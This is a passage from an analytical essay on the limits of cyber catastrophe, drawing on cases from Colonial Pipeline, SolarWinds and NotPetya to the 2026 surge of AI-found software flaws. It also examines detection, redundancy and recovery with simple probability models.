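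### Colonial Pipeline

Criminals can also cause disruption that they did not want. In May 2021 attackers used ransomware from a gang called DarkSide against the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Colonial feared the attack would spread to the pipeline's controls, so it shut the pipeline down and did not restart it for five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered about half of it.

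Three days after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, DarkSide announced that it only wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. It promised to vet the targets chosen by partners who rented its software. Within a week it said it had lost access to its servers and was closing. Security researchers linked it to a new gang, BlackMatter, which appeared that summer and promised to leave critical infrastructure alone. In September BlackMatter attacked an Iowa grain cooperative and disputed that the cooperative was critical infrastructure.

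DarkSide probably had no interest in causing a fuel shortage, but its attack led to one because the gang had not foreseen how Colonial would respond. Criminals' motives limit only the harm they expect, and a partner who rents the software may care less about the consequences than its owner does.

Fear of punishment also mattered, but mostly by leading attackers to spare computers in their own region, which left everyone else exposed. DarkSide's software checked language settings and avoided computers set to Russian or several other languages of the former Soviet Union. The first version of Conficker similarly avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, which led some analysts to suspect that its author wanted to avoid breaking local laws.

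### Volt Typhoon

In 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state hacking group, which it named Volt Typhoon, had broken into American infrastructure. In February 2024 US agencies and their allies reported that the group had compromised organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war, partly because its targets had little value for ordinary spying. China denies involvement.

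Nye cites an American journalist's claim from 2015 that Russia and China had already placed software in the US grid that could take down large parts of it. He asks whether they meant the Americans to find it, as a warning. In *Staring Down the Digital Fulda Gap*, Jan Kallberg (2021) of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point argues that an authoritarian government could also use American systems to train its hackers, or attack them to impress its own population. Outsiders who detect an intrusion therefore have to guess at its purpose.

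If the agencies are right, three of the four reasons restrain China in peacetime. A blackout would achieve little, invite retaliation and damage a trading partner. All three reasons would weaken in a war over Taiwan. The threat of punishment would add less because the United States might already be attacking Chinese forces, and much of the trade would already have stopped. A blackout of a few days could also help China a great deal if it delayed American ships. This is the case in which Gartzke expects cyberattacks to be useful, and he allowed that a "cyber Pearl Harbor" was possible if a foreign power decided it could match American conventional forces. Norms would not help much either, since the rule the United States proposed against attacking civilian infrastructure applies in peacetime.

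The lack of a catastrophic cyberattack so far shows much less than it would if major powers had been at war with each other. No two have fought directly since the Morris worm of 1988, so how they would behave in such a war is untested. A state that has access to an adversary's systems but hasn't used it may be saving it for later.

Attackers who expect to fail would have more reason to keep holding back after war broke out. Attackers can lose their access when the victim discovers it, and defenders have already removed Volt Typhoon from some networks. Kallberg points out that even a large adversary has a limited number of offensive teams and would have to choose its targets carefully. He also thinks an attack on the American homeland might unite the country, as Pearl Harbor did, instead of frightening it into giving way.

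### Skill and the wish to destroy

Many people are reassured by the claim that those who want mass destruction are not the ones with the skill to cause it, and some evidence supports this. In 2017 Nye found that terrorists had used the internet more for recruiting and coordination than for destruction. The most capable teams belonged to states with a great deal to lose.

The separation is probably more than a coincidence. A first-rate hacking team needs salaries, years of practice and a government or business that protects it, and organisations that can provide these usually depend on a working economy. Even North Korea, which has very capable hackers and few ties to other countries, relied on working markets to give value to the cryptocurrency its hackers stole from Bybit. Nye compares some non-state attackers to parasites that suffer if they kill their host, and the comparison also fits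 North Korea's hackers.

Skill and destructive intent strongly tend to be found in different people, but they have sometimes come together. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, included trained chemists. In 2000 Japanese police found that companies linked to the sect had written software for government agencies.

Suppose a group acquired the ability of a state team but valued nothing the attack would destroy. Dependence would not restrain it, because *D* would be zero. Lack of interest still might, since a group can place no value on a power grid and still have no wish to damage it. But even a small gain would be a reason to attack, because the group would count no loss against it.

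Fear of punishment would still deter the group only if it cared about something that its enemies could reach and the attack would leave intact, such as its members' lives or freedom. Expectation of failure is the most robust of the four, because even a skilled state team may be unable to control machinery or prevent repairs. But it is a weak deterrent if the group would lose little by failing. A group with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts, though its chances might fall as defenders learned from earlier attempts.

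The inequality shows why the same tools can affect two attackers differently. A state that values the damage at 100 units but would lose 500 from it would not find the attack worthwhile, however skilled it became. A group might also value the damage at 100, but suffer nothing from it and expect punishment to take away 10 units on average. With a 2% chance of success, the attack is worth 2 units to the group, so it holds back. If the tools raise that chance to 30%, the attack is worth 30 units and the group attacks.

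### How far cheap AI has weakened the separation

By late 2026 AI had made some of the necessary skill much easier to acquire, as the tests on simulated networks and the misuse of ARTEX showed. Nye had warned in 2017 that terrorists might buy destructive tools from criminals, but with a downloadable model they would not need to buy them.

Wider access to attack skills would matter even if very few people wanted mass destruction, as some invented numbers illustrate. If one person in ten million wanted it, there would be about 800 such people in the world. If one person in 100,000 had the necessary skill, and skill and intent were unrelated, the expected number with both would be 0.008. If AI gave the skill to one person in a hundred, the expected number would be eight. The real overlap could be larger or smaller, because skill and intent are probably related and the hardest operations need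 a team.

AI has mainly made it easier to break into ordinary, poorly defended networks. In tests, it has improved much less at hiding from defenders, and in May it still could not reliably attack a simulated industrial plant. The human attackers in the best-documented cases were thieves and spies, who mostly want the systems they exploit to keep working. There is no well-documented case so far of a group using AI to attempt mass destruction, but tools this capable have been widely available for only a few months.

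The separation has therefore weakened most for attacks on data, because these attacks require little knowledge of each victim. NotPetya's makers at least tried to confine it to Ukraine, but a group that wanted the damage to spread would have no reason to do so.

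## Detection and response

An attacker who wants to cause great damage has to do it before somebody intervenes. *Detection* means noticing an intrusion or a malicious program. *Containment* means keeping it from doing more harm, for instance by disconnecting infected machines or blocking the addresses from which the attacker sends commands. Patching stops others from getting in the same way but does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

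*Dwell time* is how long an intruder stays unnoticed. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, reported a median of 416 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2011 and 11 days for those of 2024. Defenders have improved, but part of the fall comes from ransomware gangs, who announce themselves to get paid. In 2024, the median was five days when the attacker told the victim and 26 days when an outsider, such as the police, did. These figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. Volt Typhoon was inside some American networks for five years, and those intrusions could not be counted until somebody noticed them.

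### How scale gives attackers away

Maschmeyer's trilemma implies that attackers who enter more networks are more likely to be noticed. If one alert employee notices them and the victim publishes the attackers' code and addresses, other organizations can search for them, and the attackers can lose access to most of their other networks too.

Detection and response take time, and some attacks happen too fast for them. In January 2003 Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software, infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. People noticed almost at once, but by then the worm had finished spreading. Attacking many machines makes detection more likely, which is a serious problem for attackers who have to stay hidden but matters much less when a program spreads faster than people can respond. An attacker could also hide in a widely shared component for months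 and then use it everywhere on the same day.

### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows file sharing. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed for that flaw. WannaCry, a ransomware worm, began using it on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and auditors estimated that patients lost about 19,000 appointments.

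Each copy of the worm first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address that afternoon for about $11, hoping to count the infections. Without his knowing it would, this stopped new copies from locking data, but it did not unlock computers that the worm had already locked.

WannaCry was detected immediately and a patch already existed, but the damage was limited mostly by the attackers' mistake. They had included a web address in the worm that stopped it from spreading once Marcus Hutchins registered it. Defenders were lucky that the address was there, though researchers routinely register such addresses, as the group that fought Conficker had done. The patch also protected everyone who had installed it. But on 27 June, six weeks after WannaCry had made the danger widely known, some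 machines were still unpatched when NotPetya spread using the same exploit, along with other methods.

### SolarWinds

Russian spies broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells network-monitoring software, in September 2019. They hid a backdoor in an update that customers began to receive on 26 March 2020. The backdoor lay dormant on each machine for up to two weeks before contacting its controllers. The security company FireEye revealed it on 13 December, 262 days after the update first went out.

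FireEye was itself a victim. Its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone for an employee's two-step login, and the employee said it was not his. Within days of FireEye's announcement, Microsoft and others took over the web address that the backdoor used and shut down many copies of it. That did not remove the spies from networks where they had already installed other ways in.

The spies exploited about a hundred organisations. If they spent six months in each on average, the victims had 600 months of exposure in total and made one discovery, a rate of about 0.17% per victim per month. At the 1% rate used earlier to illustrate Maschmeyer's trilemma, a hundred victims would together have had a 63% chance of discovering the campaign in its first month. The estimate is crude because the intrusions started at different times and some victims noticed part of what was happening.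 For example, Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had spotted suspicious traffic from its SolarWinds software in May 2020. The department, SolarWinds and FireEye all investigated it without recognising what they had found.

The login alert was a designed safeguard, and it worked. But it took a security company to trace it to its source, and the spies could have chosen not to steal from one. Detection ended the spying, but it would have come far too late to prevent sabotage. The spies had 262 days in which they could have erased data at thousands of organisations, but they wanted to read it instead.

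This type of attack still occurs. In 2026, researchers at Google and Mandiant reported that attackers had tampered with the update servers of AOMEI, a maker of backup software, between April and July, according to Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026).

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. One overworked volunteer maintained it. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful contributions, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the power to publish new versions, and on 24 February 2024 released one with a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor let whoever held a secret key run commands through the service administrators use to log in remotely.

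Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing a database when he noticed that these logins took about half a second longer than usual and used too much processing power. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release. The backdoor had mainly reached test versions of Linux. New editions of Fedora and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, were due in late April, and Jia Tan had been urging their makers to include the backdoored release.

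In the XZ Utils case, detection clearly came before the harm. Much of that was due to how Linux software is developed and released. Distributors try new software in test editions first, which allowed several weeks to find the backdoor, and Freund could read the code that was slowing him down. But no safeguard had flagged the backdoor, and Freund only looked because it was slow. A more efficient one might have gone into millions of servers. The backdoor's author may have been in a hurry, since a planned change in another Linux component would have cut the link it depended on.

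### Cases that nobody found

All three cases are known because somebody discovered them, so they cannot show how often campaigns are discovered. A published list of twenty campaigns discovered in time would look the same whether those were all the campaigns or only a tenth of them.

A method ecologists use to count fish can roughly estimate how many intrusion campaigns go undetected. If two teams search independently, one finding *a* campaigns and the other *b*, with *c* in common, the total is about *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. For example, if the teams find 40 and 30, with 12 in common, they have found 58 of about 100 campaigns. The estimate would probably be too low in practice, because both teams would tend to catch the careless intruders.

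Undiscovered intrusions weaken the claim that detection kept the harm bounded, though not the premise that the harm stayed bounded. If many intruders have had secret access to important systems and done nothing destructive with it, detection did not stop them, and their own aims or doubts probably did. The more such cases there are, the more the absence of catastrophe depends on attackers' choices rather than targets' defenses, and the less reassuring it is about an attacker with different aims.

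### The surge of 2026

Microsoft normally publishes its patches once a month, and until 2026 a typical batch fixed about a hundred flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026) reports that the count rose from 120 in May to 570 in July and 974 in September. The October batch fixed 1,413, according to Microsoft's release notes as cited in Splashtop's *Octobre 2026 Le Patch Tuesday bat à nouveau le record du CVE* (2026), though other counts range from 1,411 to 1,417. In October 2025 the count was 180, according to iTnews' *Microsoft floats "risk cohorts" as patch load hits record size* (2026).

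Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase. In May it had already written, in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), that advanced models were finding more flaws, mostly of familiar kinds, in code its engineers had studied closely. Other companies' software has flaws just as old. According to Adevărul's *Avertismentul experților după „Octombrie Negru”*, an AI-assisted search found one in Ghostscript, a 38-year-old program for converting documents and images, that could have let attackers into thousands of organisations through a single uploaded file.

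Attackers are known to have used only a small share of catalogued software flaws so far. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that software makers and researchers catalogued about 95,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to early November. Over the same period, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added 217 to its list of those known to have been used in attacks, or about one for every 440 catalogued. CISA added 245 in all of 2025, so the yearly pace has barely changed even though the number of known flaws has risen sharply. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI was creating "larger haystacks" without finding more needles.

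The list is an imperfect measure. Attackers may use a flaw for months before anyone notices, and a flaw published in October may not turn up in an attack until the next year. CISA has lost over 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). A smaller agency may be slower to add entries. Even so, a large wave of successful attacks on newly published flaws should have left some trace in the list by November.

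### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, was the hardest test of the year. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that an attack of this kind was possible but could not make one work. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that two teams using AI independently succeeded in 2026. The teams were Calif, a firm working in OpenAI's "Patch the Planet" programme, and Wiz, Google's security company.

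PHP's maintainers gave 18 hours' notice of the patch so that website owners could prepare. But somebody accidentally released a video of the attack, and others used it, with the help of AI, to work out the flaw. The details were public more than 12 hours before the patch, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, and several European governments took websites offline. Volunteers did much of the work. The patch came out on 21 October but did not at first cover older versions of PHP.

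Someone knew about the flaws even earlier, because Amazon's decoy systems recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. Amazon does not know how the attacker got the details. After the announcement, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit them, its chief executive said in the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"*.

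Confirmed break-ins were much rarer than attempts. The largest campaign that Hacktron describes took control of 24 firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a network, in four countries, and Wiz saw no complete attack succeed among the systems it monitors. Hacktron explains that an exploit built for one website usually has to be adapted for the next, because the computer's memory is arranged differently, though the Hindustan Times article calls the exploit simple to use. Hacktron found that the most advanced AI models could adapt it within hours, while the downloadable models it tested failed. The variety of targets gave some protection, as Odlyzko's defence of messy systems would predict, and so did the gap between models, which Hacktron expects to narrow.

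### Who has less time

Mandiant put the average time from patch to first exploitation at 63 days for flaws that attackers used in 2018 and 2019, and at five days for those used in 2023. PHP2Shell shows that attackers can now exploit a flaw before its patch is released. Meanwhile, the ratings firm Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026).

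A simple model shows who loses most from this. Suppose an organisation patches half its machines in *m* days, half of the rest in the next *m*, and so on. The share still unpatched after *t* days is

2^(−*t*/*m*)

If *m* is 90 days, 62% of machines are still vulnerable when an exploit arrives on day 63, and 96% when it arrives on day 5. If *m* is three days, almost none are vulnerable on day 63, but 31% are on day 5. Slow organisations are still exposed, as they were before, but those that patch promptly have lost most of the protection this gave them and now depend more on containment. Microsoft gave similar advice in its May note, ranking fast detection and containment as equal in importance to fast patching.

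Patching faster has its own risks. Staff have to test an update against the other software they run, and an engineer argues in SC Media's *What Microsoft’s largest Patch Tuesday update means to security teams* (2026) that this work falls on a few overloaded people, whom AI discovery of flaws does not help. After September's record batch of updates, Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch to repair what they had broken, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws*. American officials blamed faulty security updates for several outages in November.

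### Schneier's optimistic case

Bruce Schneier set out what he called an optimistic view in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026). He argued that AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws but helps defenders more, because a defender who patches a flaw can deny it to attackers forever. Developers can also run the same tools before release, so that new software ships without easily findable flaws. And if AI writes more programs on demand for a single user, attackers will seldom get a copy to study, and each exploit will work against fewer systems.

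He was less hopeful about old software. Many internet-connected devices and industrial systems have no security team, and some cannot be patched. He listed five unknowns, including whether AI can fix flaws as well as it finds them, how quickly customers will install the fixes, and whether attackers can manipulate the defenders' AI systems.

Events since then support his claim about repair, at least for rich companies. Microsoft fixed more than 5,100 flaws by early November. But a fix lasts "forever" only on machines where somebody installs the patch. Attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then exploit it on machines that haven't been patched.

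His first argument also depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose today's tools could find *N* flaws in a product and its maker has fixed 1,400 of them. If *N* is 2,000, an attacker who finds one at random has a 70% chance that a patch already exists. If *N* is 100,000, the chance is 1.4%, and the fixes barely hinder attackers. Two teams found the PHP flaws independently, which suggests that searchers tend to find the same things. That would favour the defender, but one coincidence is weak evidence. A reader of Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft's monthly totals may measure how many people are working on fixes, so they do not establish how many flaws there are.

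Schneier's argument works best if defenders get the strongest tools first, and AI companies have tried to arrange this. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April and launched Project Glasswing to secure critical software before similar models became common. OpenAI's programme helped find the PHP flaws and led the team that fixed them. In the UK institute's tests, downloadable models have trailed the leading ones by roughly four to seven months. A software maker can find and fix many flaws in that time, but it is barely long enough for a customer who takes three months to install a patch.

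### Whether the balance has moved

The balance has probably shifted slightly towards defenders for people whose browsers, phones and cloud services update themselves. They get thousands of repairs without doing anything, and there is no sign so far of a matching rise in attacks on them. The balance has shifted against organisations that run neglected equipment. An executive at the software company Ivanti, quoted by Krebs on Security, said that about 44% of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in edge devices and IT management products. The firewalls taken over through PHP2Shell belong to this group. A patch for flaws in Plex, a media server, was available in early August, but as of 20 October attackers were still using those flaws to install cryptocurrency miners. Experts told the New York Times that most real attacks still exploit old flaws that companies failed to patch, according to Vedomosti's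 *NYT предупредила о риске новых сбоев в работе госведомств и компаний* (2026).

Industry leaders were more pessimistic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October, "I no longer think we will be able to fix all the bugs", according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). Nobody had ever fixed them all, and Odlyzko argued that society got by anyway. Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, made the more worrying prediction that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Schneier expects repair to be slowest in industrial systems, and a power company cannot restart its control computers every time a patch arrives. Making flaws easier to find may therefore help attackers for years longer against these systems than against ordinary laptops.

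## Redundancy and recovery

Some attacks finish before anyone can respond. Their harm then depends on what still works and how quickly people can restore the rest.

### Four kinds of protection

*Redundancy* means having spare copies of something. *Diversity* means the copies do not share the same flaw. *Separation* means damage in one place cannot spread to another. *Recoverability* means people can restore a function after losing it.

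A hospital that keeps copies of its patient records on two servers has redundancy. If a disk breaks in one, the other takes over. But wiper malware that can erase one server can erase both, unless they run different software (diversity) or the malware can reach only one of them (separation). Even if the hospital loses both servers, it can recover with a usable backup and staff who know how to rebuild a server from it.

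Redundancy works extremely well against independent failures. Suppose a company has ten sites, and each independently has a 0.1 chance of failing during a storm. The chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that all ten need the same login service, which has a 0.01 chance of failing during a storm. The company then loses all its sites about once in a hundred storms, a hundred million times as often as before. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a component or flaw.

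If *n* sites each fail with probability *p*, and the shared component fails with probability *c*, the chance of losing everything is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

With these numbers, the risk is about 2% with two sites and 1.1% with three. Adding more sites cannot bring it below 1%.

Diversity makes partial failures more likely. Suppose each operating system has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that disables every computer running it. If all of a country's hospitals use the same system, there is a 1% chance of losing them all. If half of them switch to an unrelated system, the chance of losing at least half the hospitals almost doubles, to about 2%, but the chance of losing all of them in the same year falls to 0.01%. The average number of hospitals lost stays the same. For anyone worried about catastrophe, this is still a good trade, because the hospitals that still work can take the others' patients.

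### NotPetya

NotPetya is the hardest test of recovery so far, because its makers designed it to make victims' data unrecoverable. It looked like ransomware and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but the code it told each victim to send with the payment was random, so the attackers could not have used it to find a decryption key.

The attack began on 27 June 2017 through M.E.Doc, the accounting program whose updates Sandworm had tampered with. Inside a network, NotPetya used stolen American exploits against unpatched computers. It also collected passwords from each infected computer's memory and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired, it brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It hit hospitals, airports, power companies, government agencies and more than twenty banks in Ukraine, and many people could not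 pay by card.

NotPetya spread through internal networks and the private connections between offices, rather than by searching the open internet for victims. A foreign company with one branch in Ukraine could therefore lose computers on several continents, while a company with no such connection to Ukraine was mostly safe. The damage was so large because companies lacked separation within their own networks, though the separation between companies limited how far it spread.

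NotPetya cost the American drug company Merck $870 million, FedEx $400 million, the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain $384 million and the Danish shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Johansmeyer gives $90 million for Nuance, which transcribes doctors' dictation. With the food company Mondelez and the consumer-goods company Reckitt Benckiser, the total is about $2.4 billion. That is less than a quarter of the usual figure of $10 billion, which comes from a White House assessment. The rest may well be real, since NotPetya hit thousands of smaller firms, but it is much harder to check.

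Maersk carried almost a fifth of the world's container trade. Greenberg reports that NotPetya entered the company's global network through a single computer in Odesa, where an employee had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed. Seventeen of Maersk's 76 port terminals were disrupted, and lorries queued for miles outside one in New Jersey. Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 personal computers and 4,000 servers.

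Maersk had recent backups of most individual servers but none of its *domain controllers*, the machines that store the list of users and control who can log in to what. It had about 150 of these, and they constantly copied their data to one another, so each was supposed to back up the rest. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and nobody in that office had a British visa. So an employee flew the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who took it to the recovery team in England.

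Maersk's 150 domain controllers were redundant but not diverse or separated, and one was offline only by accident. Such an accident was more likely than it sounds. If each controller had a 1% chance of being offline, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was offline was 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it was 14%. Large, untidy organisations often have a machine switched off, which supports Odlyzko's view that messiness can protect people.

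Maersk's chairman said in 2018 that the company had rebuilt its systems in ten days and that shipping volume had fallen by only 20% in the meantime. Staff took bookings through WhatsApp and personal email and tracked containers by hand. Up to 600 people worked on the recovery, about 200 of them from the consulting firm Deloitte. Merck needed longer to restore production and borrowed doses of a vaccine from a US government stockpile.

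NotPetya was also easier to recover from than it might have been. It restarted each infected computer within about an hour and left it unusable, so the computer could no longer spread the program. Sandworm did not come back to wipe the machines that Maersk was rebuilding.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update made Falcon try to read a twenty-first value from a list of twenty. Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows and starts up with it, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again at every restart.

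CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. *Uncertainty in Security* (Dekker, 2025) reports that hotels, hospitals and harbours had to change their schedules or shut down. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. China, Russia and Iran avoid American software for political reasons, so the update did not directly affect them. This diversity of software limited the damage, although nobody had planned it as protection against a bad update.

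Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that could no longer start. For most of them, someone had to open a recovery menu, delete one file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a 48-digit key, and some organisations had stored those keys on servers that had also crashed. If each repair took fifteen minutes, one person would have needed about 266,000 working days to repair 8.5 million computers. The work went quickly because thousands of organisations had their own staff who could do it at the same time. Ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

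Delta Air Lines took much longer to recover than its rivals. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because it struggled to restart the system that assigns crews, and estimated its losses at $500 million.

Johansmeyer compares two estimates of the total cost, $5.4 billion from the analytics firm Parametrix and $1–3 billion from its competitor Cyence. He prefers Cyence's best estimate of $1.7 billion, partly because the higher figure would make the event costlier than WannaCry. That is a weak reason, since the update hit about forty times as many computers as WannaCry. If Delta's figure is right, that airline alone would account for nearly 30% of the $1.7 billion. But insurers told Johansmeyer that the total was not far above the insured losses, and the update destroyed no data. Malicious code sent through the same channel could have erased the disks, and recovery would then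 have required much more than restarting the computers.

### Jaguar Land Rover

A company hit by a cyberattack may have to restore more than its data and computers. Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, halted production on 1 September 2025 for about five weeks after an attack. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion. MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) reports that about 5,000 businesses suffered losses and that the Centre did not expect a full recovery before January 2026.

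The suppliers had working computers, but many could not sell their parts because JLR was not building cars. According to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, JLR was expected to bear just over half the cost, leaving up to £950 million for everyone else. A small supplier with one large customer can run out of money before that customer recovers. If it closes and its workers find other jobs, restoring JLR's computers will not bring the supplier back.

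The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. The same article cites analysts who put losses at about £50 million a week. Over five weeks that comes to £250 million, about an eighth of the Centre's £1.9 billion figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reports that the Centre counted more types of loss, including the cost of rebuilding computers and the interruption to suppliers. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that either figure could be quite inaccurate.

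A rich state can guarantee loans to many companies at once. Guarantees for a hundred companies the size of JLR would total £150 billion, about 5% of Britain's annual output, and the government would lose only what the borrowers failed to repay. During the pandemic it spent about £70 billion on wages for employees who could not work. This money keeps businesses alive while engineers repair their systems, but it cannot speed up the repair much if there are too few engineers.

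### Ukraine in wartime

Many analysts expected Russian hackers to cripple Ukraine's communications during the invasion of February 2022. In *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security*, Kott, Dubynskyi and colleagues (2024) argue that the attacks achieved little mainly because Ukraine recovered quickly. They distinguish *security*, which prevents damage, from *resilience*, which restores normal service afterwards.

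About an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, GRU hackers got into the management network of the satellite company Viasat and sent commands that overwrote the memory of thousands of modems, leaving them unable to work. Nobody could reprogram them remotely anymore, and a full repair would have meant bringing many thousands of replacements into a country at war. Ukraine switched to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, instead. Starlink terminals began to arrive four days later and eventually numbered in the tens of thousands. They also turned out to be better for controlling drones.

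Ukraine's telephone and internet service came from hundreds of providers spread across the country. Mobile operators agreed to let one another's customers use their networks, so people whose provider was down could switch to a working one. According to Kott and colleagues, the system had no central point whose loss would have cut off service everywhere.

Ukraine changed its laws before Russia's 2022 invasion to allow important data to be stored abroad. Within months, ministries, universities and companies moved much of their data to European data centres, which protected it from both missiles and hackers. In March 2022 an attack cut the network capacity of the telecoms company Ukrtelecom by 87%, and the company restored full service in 15 hours. Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, needed about a week to recover after attackers destroyed thousands of its virtual servers in December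 2023.

The paper is less convincing about how much of Russia's failure was due to resilience. Kott and colleagues mention three rival explanations but do not test them against their own: that Russia was saving its best tools, that cyberattacks are poorly suited to disabling an army, and that Russia was less capable than people thought. One co-author also worked for the Ukrainian ministry responsible for digital policy, which had an interest in the answer. Prevention also explains some of the failure. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders stopped malware aimed at electrical substations that could have cut power to about two million people.

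The recovery times are much stronger evidence. Whatever Russia was holding back, it destroyed most of Ukrtelecom's capacity and many of Kyivstar's servers. Both companies were working again within days, even though they were under repeated attack and their staff had to repair equipment near the front.

But Ukraine had help from places that Russia was not attacking. Starlink terminals came from an American company, and the data went to centres in countries at peace. A disaster that hit Europe and the United States at the same time would leave fewer places to send help from. Ukrainian units also came to depend on the same Starlink service. When a software failure took it down worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, units along the whole front lost their connections.

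### Monocultures and clouds

In September 2003 Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a paper about the dominance of Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* compared this dominance to a farm with a single crop, which one pest can destroy. Almost all desktop computers ran Windows, so a worm that could infect one could infect nearly any of them. The paper proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. As it came out, Geer lost his job at @stake, a security company that had Microsoft as a client. The trade group that published the paper represented several of Microsoft's competitors, which gave critics another reason to dismiss it.

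WannaCry and NotPetya spread through flaws in Windows and left computers with other systems largely unharmed, which supports much of the warning about software monoculture. But no Windows worm has yet done damage on the scale that the analogy with crops suggests. Windows computers differ in their settings and patches, and many are behind equipment that blocks unwanted connections, so they are much less alike than plants grown from the same seed.

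The risk has since spread from software on people's own computers to the companies that run services for them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive more than 60% of global spending on cloud infrastructure. In autumn 2025, a failure at Cloudflare disrupted X, OpenAI and Discord for hours. It was the third major outage in about a month, according to the San Antonio Observer's *Severe Internet Outages Keep Happening*. Dekker points out that the Cloudflare and CrowdStrike failures both began in systems meant to protect computers. Security programs need wide access and frequent updates, so a mistake in one can do unusual damage.

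Dekker also argues that organisations keep adding such protections because nobody can prove that removing one would be safe. He fears that the accumulated clutter could eventually make the whole system collapse. The US government's main framework for cybersecurity grew from about 400 recommended measures to about 1,200. That growth alone does not show that he is right, since many of the measures may be useful, but it is a reason to ask whether a new security product would create another single point of failure.

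Concentration can still reduce the average disruption. If 1,000 hospitals run their own email and each loses it for 20 hours a year at random times, two or three are without email at any moment, on average. If they all move to one cloud provider that fails for five hours a year, each hospital loses a quarter as much time, but all 1,000 lose the same five hours, so no hospital with working email is left to help the others.

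The American electricity grid consists of thousands of utilities and has no single switch that would shut it all down, so even a successful attack would probably stay regional, according to an Axios article summarised by ot.gr. This separation should contain an attack on one company, but it helps less if many utilities use equipment with the same flaw.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of American failures tested these protections within a single week. The official explanations involved no attacker.

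| Operator | Date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | An old defect overloaded the servers that direct users to its online services |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A flood of data disrupted old air traffic control equipment |
| Workday | 13 November | A test of its recovery site connected to live databases |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug delayed transactions |
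| Apple | 17 November | An internal update failed |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | A classified network failed during maintenance |

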